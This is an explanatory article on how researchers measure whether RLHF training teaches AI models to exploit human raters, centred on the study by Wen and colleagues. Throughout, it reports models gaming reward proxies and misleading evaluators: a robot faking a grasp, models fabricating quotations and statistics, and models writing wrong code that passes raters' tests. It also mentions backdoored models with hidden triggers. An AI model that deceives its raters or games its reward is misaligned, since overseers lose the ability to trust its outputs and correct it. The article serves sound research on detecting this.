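# Experimental designs for measuring exploitation of human feedback

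## How human feedback trains a model and where it can be exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model that imitates people, rate highly. Developers use it when a goal is easier to recognise than to write down. For example, hardly anyone could write a formula for a good summary, but most readers can say which of two summaries they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots, and developers of language models later adopted it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) called it the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

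Raters, the people who judge a model's outputs, may be paid annotators, study participants or ordinary users. Training uses their judgments as a measure of quality, so a model can raise its score by giving better answers or answers that only look better. Rater exploitation occurs when training increases human approval by making outputs more convincing without making them better. Most experiments on the subject try to distinguish this from ordinary mistakes that raters happen to miss.

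### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual training sequence as applied to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The researchers started with a model that had only learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page. Their 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts.

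From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number r. The standard way to fit it turns the gap between two scores into a predicted chance that a rater prefers output A to output B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will choose response A. That chance rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if it leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

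No person takes part in the last stage, reinforcement learning. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 unlabelled prompts at this stage. Developers can then collect fresh ratings of the new model's outputs and repeat the process.

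Using a reward model saves human time because people need to judge only a small part of the system's behavior. In the 2017 experiments, contractors compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds over each pair. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the system gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

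Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This is a reasonable way to model carelessness. Random errors fall in both directions and largely cancel given enough comparisons, but errors that most raters make in the same direction do not cancel, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from preferences.

Most implementations also hold the model near its starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, subtracted a penalty from the reward:

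reward = r − β log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the same summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is partly meant to keep the trained model from producing outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores mean little.

Developers now use several variants of this training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers methods in which an AI system supplies the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes algorithms that train the language model directly on pairs of outputs, without a reward model. Skipping the reward model does not remove the raters' blind spots when humans judge the pairs.

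### True quality, human rating and proxy reward

Every design for detecting rater exploitation compares some of the same quantities. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study with human raters before and after training, gives them names. True quality, R*, is what the developers want, such as a working program or a correct answer. Establishing it typically takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do throughout training. The human rating, R^human, is an individual rater's verdict, usually given under time pressure. The proxy reward, R^train, is the score that training maximises, and in most pipelines it comes from the reward model.

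For a summariser, true quality is how faithfully the summary conveys the post. The human rating is a labeller's choice between two summaries, and the proxy reward is the reward model's prediction of that choice. A model can exploit the reward model's errors in predicting the choice, or the labeller's errors in judging which summary is more faithful. Researchers have studied the first far more than the second, largely because it is easier to detect.

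### Exploiting the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues trained a set of summarisers with weaker and weaker penalties, so that each was optimised harder against the reward model, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labellers' preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. One Reddit user had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-trained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in a burst of profanity and a plea for help. Its summaries of other people's posts followed much the same template.

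Exploiting a reward model differs in practice from exploiting a person because someone who reads the output can spot a trick that works only on the reward model, and can reject the output without a gold standard. Wen and colleagues add that exploiting the reward model is also easier for a model to learn than exploiting a person. Training optimises the proxy reward directly but doesn't use the judgements of later human evaluators, so a trick learned from the reward model fools those evaluators only if it carries over to them.

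Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the failure develops. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model, the "gold" model, play the part of the raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, from which they trained smaller proxy reward models, and they then optimised language models against the proxies. They measured distance d as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's outputs have drifted from those of the starting model. Where optimisation consisted of drawing many outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

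R(d) = d(α − βd)

with α and β constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the penalty weight above). The curve is an upturned parabola. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the model is back where it began, although its proxy score has gone on rising. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a logarithm in the formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a strictly lower true reward, and cites evidence of the same inverted U in methods that use no reward model.

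In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the peak, but the penalty on drift did not. The penalty worked like stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. These findings all concern the difference between proxy and rating. The gold model itself imitates human raters, so the set-up contains no independent measure of the truth, and an output that would mislead those raters could earn a high gold score. A better reward model would not solve this problem, because even a perfect one would reproduce the raters' mistakes.

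### Exploiting the person

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about research by Christiano and colleagues, describes an early case of a simulated robot exploiting human feedback. The robot was supposed to grasp objects, and raters watched short clips of its behaviour and picked the better clip. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

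On a flat screen, a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. Raters reasonably preferred clips that looked like a grasp from what they could see, the learned reward reflected their preference, and reinforcement learning maximised that reward. No component malfunctioned, yet the object stayed where it was. More comparisons from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the error. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. The post doesn't report how many raters chose the false grasp or how often, so the episode shows that ordinary feedback can produce such behaviour, but not how frequently it does.

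Casper and colleagues use the episode to illustrate what they call partial observability, in which the rater does not see everything that determines whether the output is good. They extend the idea to raters who have all the information but not the time or attention to use it. Someone with a few minutes to check an answer about a long document is in much the same position as someone watching the robot through one camera, because the answer can fit everything the rater has looked at and still be wrong.

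The reward model can carry such weaknesses into training, so a language model might learn to exploit raters it never interacts with. If raters tend to reward confident rhetoric, a reward model fitted to their choices will probably score rhetoric highly too, and a language model that learns to produce it will get higher scores from both. Wen and colleagues state this as the hypothesis behind their study. Asking raters whether they like the finished model offers little protection because, as Casper and colleagues point out, the evaluation then relies on the same signal as the training, and the two will tend to fail together.

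### Four outcomes and four rates

Raters in training mostly compare outputs. To detect exploitation, researchers more often ask for a verdict on each output by itself, right or wrong, and set it against a gold label, the answer that the study treats as true. An output is then right or wrong, and the rater approves or rejects it. Suppose a rater judges 100 answers (the numbers are illustrative):

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
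|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Answer is wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Correctness is the share of answers that are right, 50 in 100. Approval is the share that the rater judges to be right, 55 in 100. The rater error rate is the share of verdicts that disagree with the gold label. The rater rejected 15 right answers and approved 20 wrong ones, so the error rate is 35%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater approved, 20 of 50, or 40%.

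The next table shows two possible results of training the model, one in which it answers more questions correctly and one in which its wrong answers become more persuasive.

| | Before training | After: more answers right | After: wrong answers more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, approved | 35 | 49 | 35 |
| Right, rejected | 15 | 21 | 15 |
| Wrong, approved | 20 | 12 | 26 |
| Wrong, rejected | 30 | 18 | 24 |
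| Correctness | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Approval | 55% | 61% | 61% |
| Rater error rate | 35% | 33% | 41% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 40% | 52% |

Approval rises by six points for both models, so a developer who tracks only approval cannot tell them apart. Gains in approval do often come with gains in quality. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and InstructGPT models made things up about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should contain only what the prompt supplies. Other gains are harder to classify. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers that wrote longer summaries than people did. When they controlled for length, the preference for the models' summaries over the human-written ones fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. Whether the extra length was padding or useful coverage depends on what one wants from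 a summary.

Correctness has the opposite weakness because it contains no information about raters. A model can get more questions right while its remaining errors become harder for them to catch.

The rater error rate combines two kinds of mistake, approving wrong answers and rejecting right ones, and these can move in opposite directions. If training makes every answer more persuasive, including the right ones, the rater might approve all 50 right answers and 30 of the 50 wrong ones. The error rate would fall from 35% to 30%, which looks like progress, but the false positive rate would rise from 40% to 60%.

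That makes the false positive rate the most direct measure of the four, but it can also rise with no change in persuasiveness. Suppose the 50 wrong answers in the first table consist of 25 blunders, of which the rater approves 5, and 25 subtle errors, of which the rater approves 15. Training then corrects 20 of the blunders and changes nothing else. The rater approves about 16 of the 30 remaining wrong answers, so the false positive rate rises from 40% to 53% because most of the easily caught errors are gone. Wen and colleagues guard against this by calculating the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. (Their printed formulas for the error and false positive rates use the training reward, but their definitions in words clearly mean the human verdict.) This restriction keeps the questions the same before and after training, but it shrinks the sample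 and leaves out answers that training turned from right to wrong.

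## When an error counts as fooling the rater

A rater may approve a wrong answer because the question was hard or the rater was hurried, without the model having exploited anyone. Researchers distinguish a fooled rater from a missed error by the effect on raters, the cause of that effect in training, or the model's internal state. A study designed around one of these criteria may provide little evidence about the other two.

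### Effect, cause and internal state

The definition by effect concerns only what happens to the rater. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) applies the term "deception" to behaviour that gives people false beliefs and serves the system's objectives, whatever goes on inside the system. In a rating study, that means raters approve more wrong outputs than they did before, so the experimenter needs gold labels, the raters' verdicts and a baseline model. The baseline matters because a high rate of approved errors can come entirely from the choice of questions. In a user study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants agreed with 78.2% of a model's wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, and they attribute the result to that choice.

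The definition by cause adds that training for approval must have produced the rise. Rater exploitation is causal in this sense, so to establish it researchers have to compare models that differ only in what training rewarded. Ideally, they also trace the steps from preference data to behaviour. The theoretical paper *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data tilts the reward and the tilted reward shifts behaviour. If raters liked flattery but the reward model did not learn that preference, for example, training would have nothing to amplify.

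On the standard philosophical view, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises it, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, so someone who misleads by accident does not deceive. Applying this definition to a language model requires some measure of what the model internally treats as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) prompts a model twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to say something else, and counts the neutral answer as the model's belief. It classes a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and treats a belief that contradicts the facts as only an inaccuracy.

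Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure something looser than lying. They borrow from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to its truth. They take p, the probability that a model gives to a statement when asked about it in multiple-choice form, and y, which is 1 if the model then claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims the opposite. The Bullshit Index is

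index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. A model that claims what it finds probable scores near 0, even if its beliefs are mistaken. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, and the negative sign of r identifies it. A score near 1 means that the claims have almost nothing to do with the beliefs. Liang and colleagues found that the index rose after RLHF.

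All these measures infer belief from more outputs, and the inference can be wrong. Researchers often elicit lies by placing a model in a fictional scenario, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the model may just be playing a character. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a behavioural test that changes the facts the system observes and checks whether it acts differently, without referring to mental states. If a shopping assistant recommends a phone for its 5G when the product sheet lists 5G, and still does so after the sheet changes to "no", its behaviour does not identify any belief about the feature.

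The definitions can classify the same answer differently. A model trained on approval might learn to argue fluently for wrong answers that it also internally treats as correct. It fools raters under the definitions based on effect and cause, but is only mistaken under the one based on the model's internal state. The damage to a developer who relies on approval ratings is the same either way. The difference matters more for detection, because a method that looks for conflict between what a model believes and what it claims will miss this case.

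### Unintended and induced sophistry

Wen and colleagues distinguish misleading behaviour by whether anyone intended it. Unintended sophistry arises from ordinary training, while researchers deliberately produce induced sophistry through the prompt, the training data or the reward. They classify earlier work by whether each of these three elements was innocuous and whether the resulting model misled human evaluators.

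| System | Innocuous reward | Innocuous training data | Innocuous prompt | Misled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat in a video game that circles and hits the same target repeatedly | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Summariser that exploits an automatic score and becomes barely readable | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Assistant whose answers grow longer and worse under a learned reward | yes | yes | yes | no |
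| Assistant told to deceive its readers subtly | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Programmer that writes vulnerable code when a hidden trigger appears | yes | no | no | not tested |
| Assistant trained on deliberately flawed rewards | no | yes | yes | not tested |
| Models trained by Wen and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Their own study is the only one with "yes" in every column, though one of those entries is debatable. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, which a sceptic could call a deliberately weak reward. But they chose it after watching evaluators check programs with a few simple tests, and it correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

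Experiments on induced sophistry can still show what is possible. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics and, in its "sneaky" role, rewarded it for wrong solutions that convinced a smaller checking model. As training went on, people working under time limits also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions. Tricks learned against a model can therefore carry over to people, which is the concern with reward models. Because the researchers rewarded wrong answers, the experiment gives no estimate of how often ordinary training has this effect.

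Wen and colleagues also tested whether a detector developed on an induced case works on an unintended one. The detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had reported a score of 99.3% on the programmer with the hidden trigger, where 50% is chance. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF. Perhaps that model did not internally represent its wrong programs as wrong. The probe may also have been the wrong instrument, since earlier researchers built the original from the contrast between "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model is a helpful AI. The result does not show which explanation is right.

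### Fewer obvious errors, higher false positive rate

The false positive rate rises if training mostly removes the errors that raters catch easily, even when nobody seeks to mislead. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 60 with obvious errors and 40 with subtle ones. Raters approve 10% of the answers with obvious errors and 60% of those with subtle errors, or 6 + 24 = 30 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 30%. Training then corrects 50 of the answers with obvious errors and changes nothing else. Raters approve 1 + 24 = 25 of the 50 wrong answers left, so the rate rises to 50% even though they approve fewer wrong answers than before.

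### Lenient raters and confused raters

The false positive rate can also rise because raters approve more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates that change from a loss of the ability to tell right from wrong. It assumes that each output leaves the rater with an impression of how likely it is to be right. The impressions form one bell curve for wrong outputs and another, further up the scale, for right ones, and the rater approves every output whose impression exceeds some threshold. Let h be the share of right outputs approved and f the false positive rate. Then

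d′ = z(h) − z(f)
criterion = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. The criterion is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means a more lenient rater.

Suppose that training moves h from 70% to 85% and f from 40% to 60%. Sensitivity stays at about 0.78, while the criterion drops from −0.14 to −0.64. The raters distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but they approve more readily.

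A drop in the criterion can come from the outputs as well as from the raters. If training makes every output look somewhat better, both bell curves move up relative to a fixed threshold, and the formulas give the same result as if the curves had stayed in place and the rater had lowered the threshold. Experimenters can distinguish these cases by mixing outputs from both models and hiding which model produced each one. Raters then cannot apply a laxer threshold to one model, so any shift must come from the outputs.

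*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated such a shift by adding explanations to fixed answers. The judges were 14 AI models checking answers to questions about images, so the numbers may not hold for people. An ordinary justification reduced rejections of wrong answers from 42.4% to 29.7% and rejections of right answers from 23.3% to 12.6%. The criterion fell by 0.39 on average, with no clear change in d′. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the gains on right answers nearly offset the losses on wrong ones. Explanations with no content specific to the question did not make the judges more lenient, so extra text alone did not cause the shift.

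In one of Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiments, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points and the rater error rate by 7.4, while correctness fell by 1.8, according to the reading of their chart in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). These changes imply that, as a share of all answers, wrong answers that raters approved rose by about 9.3 points and right answers that they approved by about 0.1. Leniency alone would have raised both shares, but the second barely changed, so the raters must have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

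Even a decline in d′ doesn't prove that errors became more persuasive. In the example with obvious and subtle errors, if raters approve 70% of right answers throughout, d′ falls from 1.05 to 0.52 only because the obvious errors are gone. Signal detection can rule out leniency as the explanation, but not a changing mix of errors.

### Does leniency caused by polish count?

Whether a more lenient rater makes more mistakes depends on how often the model is right. With c for correctness,

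error = c(1 − h) + (1 − c)f

The two terms are the rejected right outputs and the approved wrong ones. The same shift in approval, from 70% to 85% for right outputs and from 40% to 60% for wrong ones, has these effects:

| Correctness | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 46.5% |
| 50% | 35% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 33% | 28.5% |

When correctness is above about 57%, leniency reduces the number of wrong verdicts, which is a serious argument against calling it exploitation. People may also start out too strict. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with advice from an AI that was right 77% of the time. When the AI correctly contradicted someone's first judgment, that person switched only 34% of the time. Using a signal detection model, they attribute the lost accuracy partly to weak discrimination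 and partly to people relying on the advice too little.

Polish can also be informative. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had 125 high-school graduates judge AI answers to hard science problems, half of them wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it generates before answering, accepted 75.0% and 54.0%. Those who instead saw a one-sided argument for the answer accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", but this description fits the traces poorly, because they came with more approval of right answers and no more of wrong ones. Sensitivity, measured as d′, was 0.16 with the answer alone, 0.57 with traces and 0.44 even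 with one-sided arguments. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so the smaller differences could be noise.

Other evidence is less favourable to polish. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants who checked AI answers using model-written explanations relied on the AI more, which was associated with poorer detection of its errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a possible reason in a question-answering game. Quotations and word overlap predicted which explanations players would choose, but the best predictors of a correct answer were ratings of how well the explanation reflected an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was.

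The argument for counting leniency as exploitation is that developers use approval to measure progress. At 50% correctness, the shift in the example raises approval from 55% to 72.5% with no additional right answers. If training caused the shift, it meets the definition of rater exploitation, even if the model is accurate enough that the raters' error rate falls. Leniency still needs a different remedy from a loss of discrimination, because clearer instructions or higher pay for catching errors might restore the raters' threshold but wouldn't teach them to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that studies that report only accuracy and agreement with the AI can't detect a shifted threshold, so experimenters need to publish h and f separately.

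### Matching, sorting and a control model

The simplest remedy for the changing mix of errors is to match items, as Wen and colleagues did. In the example, raters had already approved 25 of the 50 answers that stayed wrong, so the matched rate is 50% before and after, and the apparent rise disappears.

Matching does not keep the error itself constant. For one programming problem in the study by Wen and colleagues, the starting model's program passed none of the benchmark's tests, while the trained model's passed 26.8% of them and got past an evaluator who had written four tests of their own. Both programs count as wrong, but the trained model's was arguably better. For another problem, the trained model's program passed fewer of the benchmark's tests than the starting model's, 26.8% against 58.3%, but passed every test the evaluators wrote. Both cases get the same all-or-nothing gold label,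 though only the second clearly looks like exploitation.

Researchers can instead sort errors by difficulty and compare rates within each class. In the example, the rates stay at 10% for obvious errors and 60% for subtle ones, which is the correct result because nothing became more convincing. Sorting fails when training disguises errors without correcting them. If training turned the same 50 obvious errors into subtle ones, raters would approve 55 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 30, but the rates within each class would stay the same. Matching would catch this. Sorting also needs judges of difficulty who do not know the raters' verdicts, since otherwise any error that fooled someone would count as subtle.

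Neither method identifies the cause. To find it, researchers can train a control model from the same starting point and reward it for true correctness. The control will also lose its obvious errors, and any rise in its false positive rate comes from something other than the pursuit of approval. When Wen and colleagues did this, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less than under the approval-based reward.

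The comparison may exaggerate the effect of that reward. In the question-answering task, training rewarded the control only for choosing the right answer, and its explanations were generally unconvincing. Evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted as not approving, so poor writing may have kept the control's false positive rate low. Training only for correct answers could also bias the comparison the other way, since Kirchner and colleagues found that it made a model's solutions harder for people under time pressure to evaluate.

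A cleaner control would hold the answers fixed and vary only their presentation. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a suitable setup, in which one model solves the problem and another learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. The paper leaves studies with human evaluators to future work.

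## Comparing approval with correctness before and after training

The most direct way to look for rater exploitation is to have people judge a model's answers to the same questions before and after training, using questions with known correct answers. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) used this design. They reasoned that if RLHF taught a model to mislead, approval would rise more than correctness, and the raters' error rate and false positive rate would also rise.

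They argue that developers need such a test because a model that misleads people can also mislead a developer who checks it by reading a few outputs. Companies also train and advertise models using crowdsourced ratings, which often come from anonymous users who spend a minute or so on each judgment.

### Tasks with checkable answers

The comparison needs a measure of correctness that does not depend on the raters, such as an answer key or a test suite. Persuasive arguments cannot change the result of these checks. Checking an output against a key also takes almost no effort, so researchers can train a control model with correctness as the reward. Open-ended tasks such as giving advice are less suitable because their quality is usually judged by another person, who may have the same blind spots as the raters.

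The task must also be hard enough that raters can be fooled. QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long English texts, meets both requirements. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had 22 writers read whole passages, averaging 5,159 tokens (words or pieces of words), and write questions with four options each. Three to five annotators then read each passage without a time limit and answered the questions, and the majority answer became the gold label. The researchers dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most annotators found ambiguous, leaving 6,737 of 7,620. When new readers answered a sample of the questions, their majority vote matched the gold label 93.5% of the time.

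Other annotators could search each passage for only 40 seconds, and on half of the questions most of them chose a wrong option. Hurried readers therefore often miss answers that patient readers can usually find, so a model's argument could influence a hurried rater even though the correct answer is not in doubt.

Wen and colleagues cut each question to two options, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Their second task was APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs the program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

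### Models and training signals

Both starting models had seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For question answering, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a general language model, on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on reference solutions to 2,148 problems. They then trained the models with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, on 8,525 questions and 2,165 programming problems.

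The question-answering experiments used two reward models, in separate training runs. The task-specific one was trained on earlier evaluations of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages, made by people with no time limit. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see the outputs of two models and choose the better one. The general reward model gives stronger support for the claim that the sophistry was unintended, because developers widely accept Chatbot Arena as a source of human feedback and nobody designed its ratings to reward misleading answers.

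For programming, Wen and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests, meaning those that the most programs from the starting model passed. They based this choice on a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers.

This reward, based on two easy tests, predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than true correctness on the full test suite did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.49). It brings the raters' main weakness, a reliance on simple tests, into training, as a reward model brings raters' weaknesses into ordinary RLHF.

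### Raters, time limits and pay

For question answering, the researchers hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelancing site. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each made ten practice judgments, after which the researchers dismissed people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. For programming, they hired 20 people, mostly computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, and kept ten after removing those who submitted evaluations that looked like ChatGPT's or wrote careless tests. This screening probably left raters who were harder to fool than typical annotators, which makes the researchers' hypothesis harder to support.

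Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and could see the passage, both options and the model's argument. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. The interface blocked copying so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT. Raters did not know whether an output came from the starting model or the trained one. No rater saw the same question twice, because a second look might have made the judgment easier, so different people judged the two models' answers to each question.

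Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only confidence above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. For question answering, they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 otherwise. The programming payments depended on confidence:

| Programming verdict | Payment |
|---|---|
| Right, 100% confident | $9 |
| Right, 75% confident | $4 |
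| Unsure | $2 |
| Wrong, 75% confident | $2 |
| Wrong, 100% confident | $1 |

Wen and colleagues note that this payment rule is not a proper scoring rule, which would pay people the most on average for reporting their true confidence. If a rater thinks a verdict has probability p of being right, the expected payment is 1 + 8p dollars for claiming full confidence and 2 + 2p dollars for claiming 75%, so full confidence pays more whenever p exceeds one in six. A rater who is guessing expects $5 for claiming full confidence and $3 for claiming 75%. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" responses, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as probabilities. The verdicts are more reliable than the confidence figures, because raters still earn the most by choosing the side they think is more likely.

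### Results

Approval rose under all three training signals. Correctness fell by 1.8 percentage points in the run with the general reward model and barely changed in the other two.

| | Question answering, general reward model | Question answering, task-specific reward model | Programming, two simplest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Rater error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
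| False positive rate | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong, so the loss of easy errors during training cannot explain the increases of 18 to 24 points. Both question-answering runs began from the same model, yet its false positive rate before training was 46.7% in one and 41.0% in the other, probably because the set of questions both models got wrong depends on the trained model. This gap of almost six points gives some sense of how much the rates can vary for reasons unrelated to training, and the increases are three to four times as large.

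Approval, correctness and the error rate together determine how approval changed for right and wrong answers separately. The change in approved wrong answers, as a share of all answers, is

(change in approval + change in error rate − change in correctness) / 2

If correctness did not change at all in the task-specific run, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved right answers fell by 4.8 points. In programming, approved wrong programs rose by about 14 points and approved right programs did not change. In both runs, as in the run with the general reward model, leniency alone cannot explain the rise in approval.

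### An error rate above one half

A rater who tosses a coin is wrong half of the time. The raters in the task-specific run were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, so they would have done better by reversing every verdict. The formula for the error rate shows what that requires. With h the share of right answers that raters approve, f the share of wrong answers that they approve, and correctness at 50%, it becomes

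error rate = 50% + (f − h) / 2

An error rate of 58.5% after training then means that raters were 17 percentage points more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one. Before training, when the error rate was 42.9%, they were 14 points more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one.

The 50% figure for correctness is approximate. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR Blogposts critique by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports about 52% before training and 50% after in the run with the general reward model. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number, because raters who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones can reach an error rate of 58.5% only if correctness is below 41.5% or above 58.5%. They would have to approve nearly everything in the first case and reject nearly everything in the second.

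Ignorance alone would therefore not produce this result. Something in the trained model's answers, or in the questions, misled raters. The choice of options may explain this. Wen and colleagues kept the wrong option that had attracted the most votes, so many wrong answers would seem plausible to a hurried reader even without a good argument. The starting model often argued for them clumsily, which warned raters off. If training removed the clumsiness, raters would have had little to go on except how plausible each option sounded, and may often have favored the wrong one. The researchers did not test this explanation.

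Counting "unsure" as rejection may also have raised the error rate. An "unsure" verdict is scored as an error when the answer is right but not when it is wrong, so more hesitation over right answers would add errors without anyone believing a falsehood. Hesitation can't explain the false positive rate of 65.1%, though, because a false positive requires a rater to judge a wrong answer correct.

The raters were also weak judges before training, because of the three-minute limit, whose realism is open to dispute. If 52% of answers were right, approving every answer would be wrong 48% of the time, and the raters in the general run were wrong 40.8% of the time. After training they were wrong 48.2% of the time, against 50% for blind approval, so their advantage over blind approval fell from 7.2 percentage points to 1.8.

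### How the trained models misled raters

In question answering, both the starting model and the trained model made up evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the starting model gave a general explanation for the wrong option. The trained model argued for the same option with what looked like quotations from the passage, including named economists and a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. A rater agreed with the trained model, citing the statistics. The trained model also argued for one option throughout, whereas the starting model sometimes switched options partway through. When the trained model's reasoning was faulty, the error tended to be in a causal step that sounded reasonable.

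In programming, raters often looked first for lines that would crash on unusual inputs. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that they existed, and a rater recognized from that line that the program was wrong. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five tests that the rater wrote. In general, the trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more branching paths, which made them harder to read. Raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests, and training had rewarded the model for passing similar tests.

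The model never saw the evaluators' tests, so passing them is evidence that a trick learned from a proxy can carry over to people. However, the proxy and the evaluators' tests were similar, because the researchers had modelled the proxy on how evaluators test programs. Some of the change is also real improvement, since code that doesn't crash on unusual inputs is better even when it gives the wrong answer.

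### Checks on other explanations

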